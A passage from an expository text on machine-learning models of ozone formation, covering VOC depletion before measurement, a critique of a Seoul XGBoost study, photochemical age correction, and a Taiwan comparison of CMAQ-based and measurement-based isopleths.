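Their variable importances depended heavily on the layout of the table. VOC accounted for 2.1 percent of the total importance in 2016 when all compounds were added into one column, and 63.4 percent when each compound had its own. Splitting the column raised the R² in 2015 only from 0.77 to 0.82. The separate columns contain more information, because mixtures with the same total can produce different amounts of ozone. But they also give the algorithm many more chances to select a VOC, and the compounds' importances are summed to get the VOC share.

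### Compounds that react before they reach the monitor

Separate columns for each compound create a new problem, because the most reactive compounds may be nearly gone by the time the air reaches the instrument. Hydroxyl radicals (OH) remove a compound at a rate proportional to its concentration, so the amount left after time t is

C(t) = C(0) × exp(−k × [OH] × t)

where k is the compound's rate constant. The table uses rate constants from a study of Seoul and assumes 5 million OH radicals per cubic centimetre, a typical value for a sunny day:

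| Compound | k (10⁻¹² cm³ per molecule per second) | Left after 3 hours | Lost in 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 1.2 | 94% | 0.6% |
| Toluene | 5.7 | 74% | 3% |
| Trimethylbenzenes | 36 | 14% | 18% |
| Isoprene | 100 | 0.5% | 42% |

Suppose two parcels of air start with 1 ppb of trimethylbenzenes. One reaches the monitor at once, with 1 ppb left and 30 ppb of ozone. The other arrives after three hours in the sun, with 0.14 ppb left and 60 ppb of ozone. A model fitted to such records will associate trimethylbenzenes with low ozone, although their reactions helped to form ozone. A slow-reacting compound such as acetone accumulates while ozone forms, and some acetone is a product of the same reactions, so the model will associate it with high ozone. Measured concentrations are therefore partly a result of the chemistry that the analyst wants to study.

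Hu, Kim and colleagues found this pattern at a roadside site in Seoul (*Reactivity Over Abundance*, a June 2026 preprint and the source of the rate constants). They fitted XGBoost to ozone measurements from April 2022. The model ranked acetone above toluene as a driver of ozone and gave toluene and the trimethylbenzenes negative or negligible effects. In a detailed chemical model of the same air, toluene ranked higher and supplied about ten times as many of the peroxy radicals that drive ozone formation as acetone did.

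The study used SHAP instead of partial dependence to interpret the model, but the choice matters little here because the misleading association is in the fitted function. A partial dependence curve for trimethylbenzenes would probably slope the wrong way too.

To address this, Hu and colleagues replaced each concentration with its change over 18 minutes and predicted the change in ozone over the same interval. They interpreted a fall in a compound's concentration as chemical consumption. In the new model, falls in fast-reacting compounds were associated with rises in ozone, and the association was generally stronger for compounds with a larger k. They conclude that the model recovered the kinetics of ozone formation from observations alone.

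The values in the table make this interpretation doubtful, at least for the compounds that react more slowly. Toluene averaged 4.5 ppb at the site, and chemistry would remove about 3 percent of it, or 0.14 ppb, in 18 minutes. Its concentration had a standard deviation of 6 ppb over the month. Because a fixed instrument measures different air at the start and end of the interval, a shift in the wind or a few passing vehicles could easily change the measured concentration by more than the chemical loss.

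Air movement can also create the association that the study attributes to chemistry. When a fresh exhaust plume reaches the monitor, concentrations of aromatic compounds rise and NO destroys ozone. The aromatics fall and ozone recovers once the plume leaves. The model includes the change in NOx, which should account for part of this effect, and the hour of day, which captures only the regular pattern of traffic.

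Hu and colleagues checked for dilution by comparing each compound's decline with that of CO. Trimethylbenzenes fell faster than CO, as they should if they react, while toluene fell along with it. This supports the method for trimethylbenzenes and undermines it for toluene. The new model accordingly gave toluene a slope near zero. They attribute this to toluene's slow reaction, but they had criticised the original model for undervaluing toluene against the radical budget, and the new model does not correct that. A compound's slope per ppb also differs from its total contribution to ozone, since an abundant compound with a small slope can produce more ozone than a rare one with a steep slope.

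The general agreement with rate constants is still some evidence for the method, though it comes from one site and one month. A decisive test would use output from a transport model, where the analyst knows how much of each compound reacted and how much blew away.

For the same problem, Zhan and colleagues instead estimated how long the air had been exposed to OH and calculated each compound's concentration before it reacted. In 2014 this correction raised average total VOC from 20.3 to 28.1 ppb, and the compounds' importances in the forest then matched standard estimates of their ozone-forming potential more closely. Because the correction uses known rate constants, the forest did not learn that chemistry from the data. The correction is also sensitive to errors in the estimated exposure, especially for the compounds that react fastest. With the exposure assumed in the table, it multiplies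 isoprene by about 220, and a 10 percent overestimate of the exposure would raise that factor to about 380.

### Similar accuracy, different isopleths in Taiwan

*Ozone response modeling to NOx and VOC emissions* (Kuo and Fu, 2023) compares isopleths for Taiwan from three sources: CMAQ, a machine-learning model that corrects CMAQ with measurements, and a machine-learning model based on measurements and other data without CMAQ. The isopleths show how the daily peak of 8-hour average ozone responds to local emissions.

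| Source of the isopleths | Correlation with measured ozone |
|---|---|
| CMAQ | 0.41 to 0.80 |
| CMAQ corrected with measurements | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Machine learning without CMAQ | 0.89 to 0.94 |

The two machine-learning models predicted ozone about equally well, but their isopleths differed. Kuo and Fu found that the model without CMAQ gave biased ozone levels and distorted responses to the NOx/VOC ratio, and they warn that such a model could lead regulators to control the wrong precursor. In the corrected model, NOx arriving from mainland China in April makes every region of Taiwan more sensitive to local VOC emissions.

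The comparison is strong evidence that a model's accuracy on observed ozone does not determine its response to emissions, but weaker evidence about which response is right. Kuo and Fu used the corrected model as their reference, and its response to emissions comes largely from CMAQ, which was the least accurate of the three at predicting ozone. They preferred the corrected model because of the chemistry in CMAQ's equations. Chamber measurements in Taiwan like those in Pasadena and Redlands could test that chemistry directly, at least for locally produced ozone.
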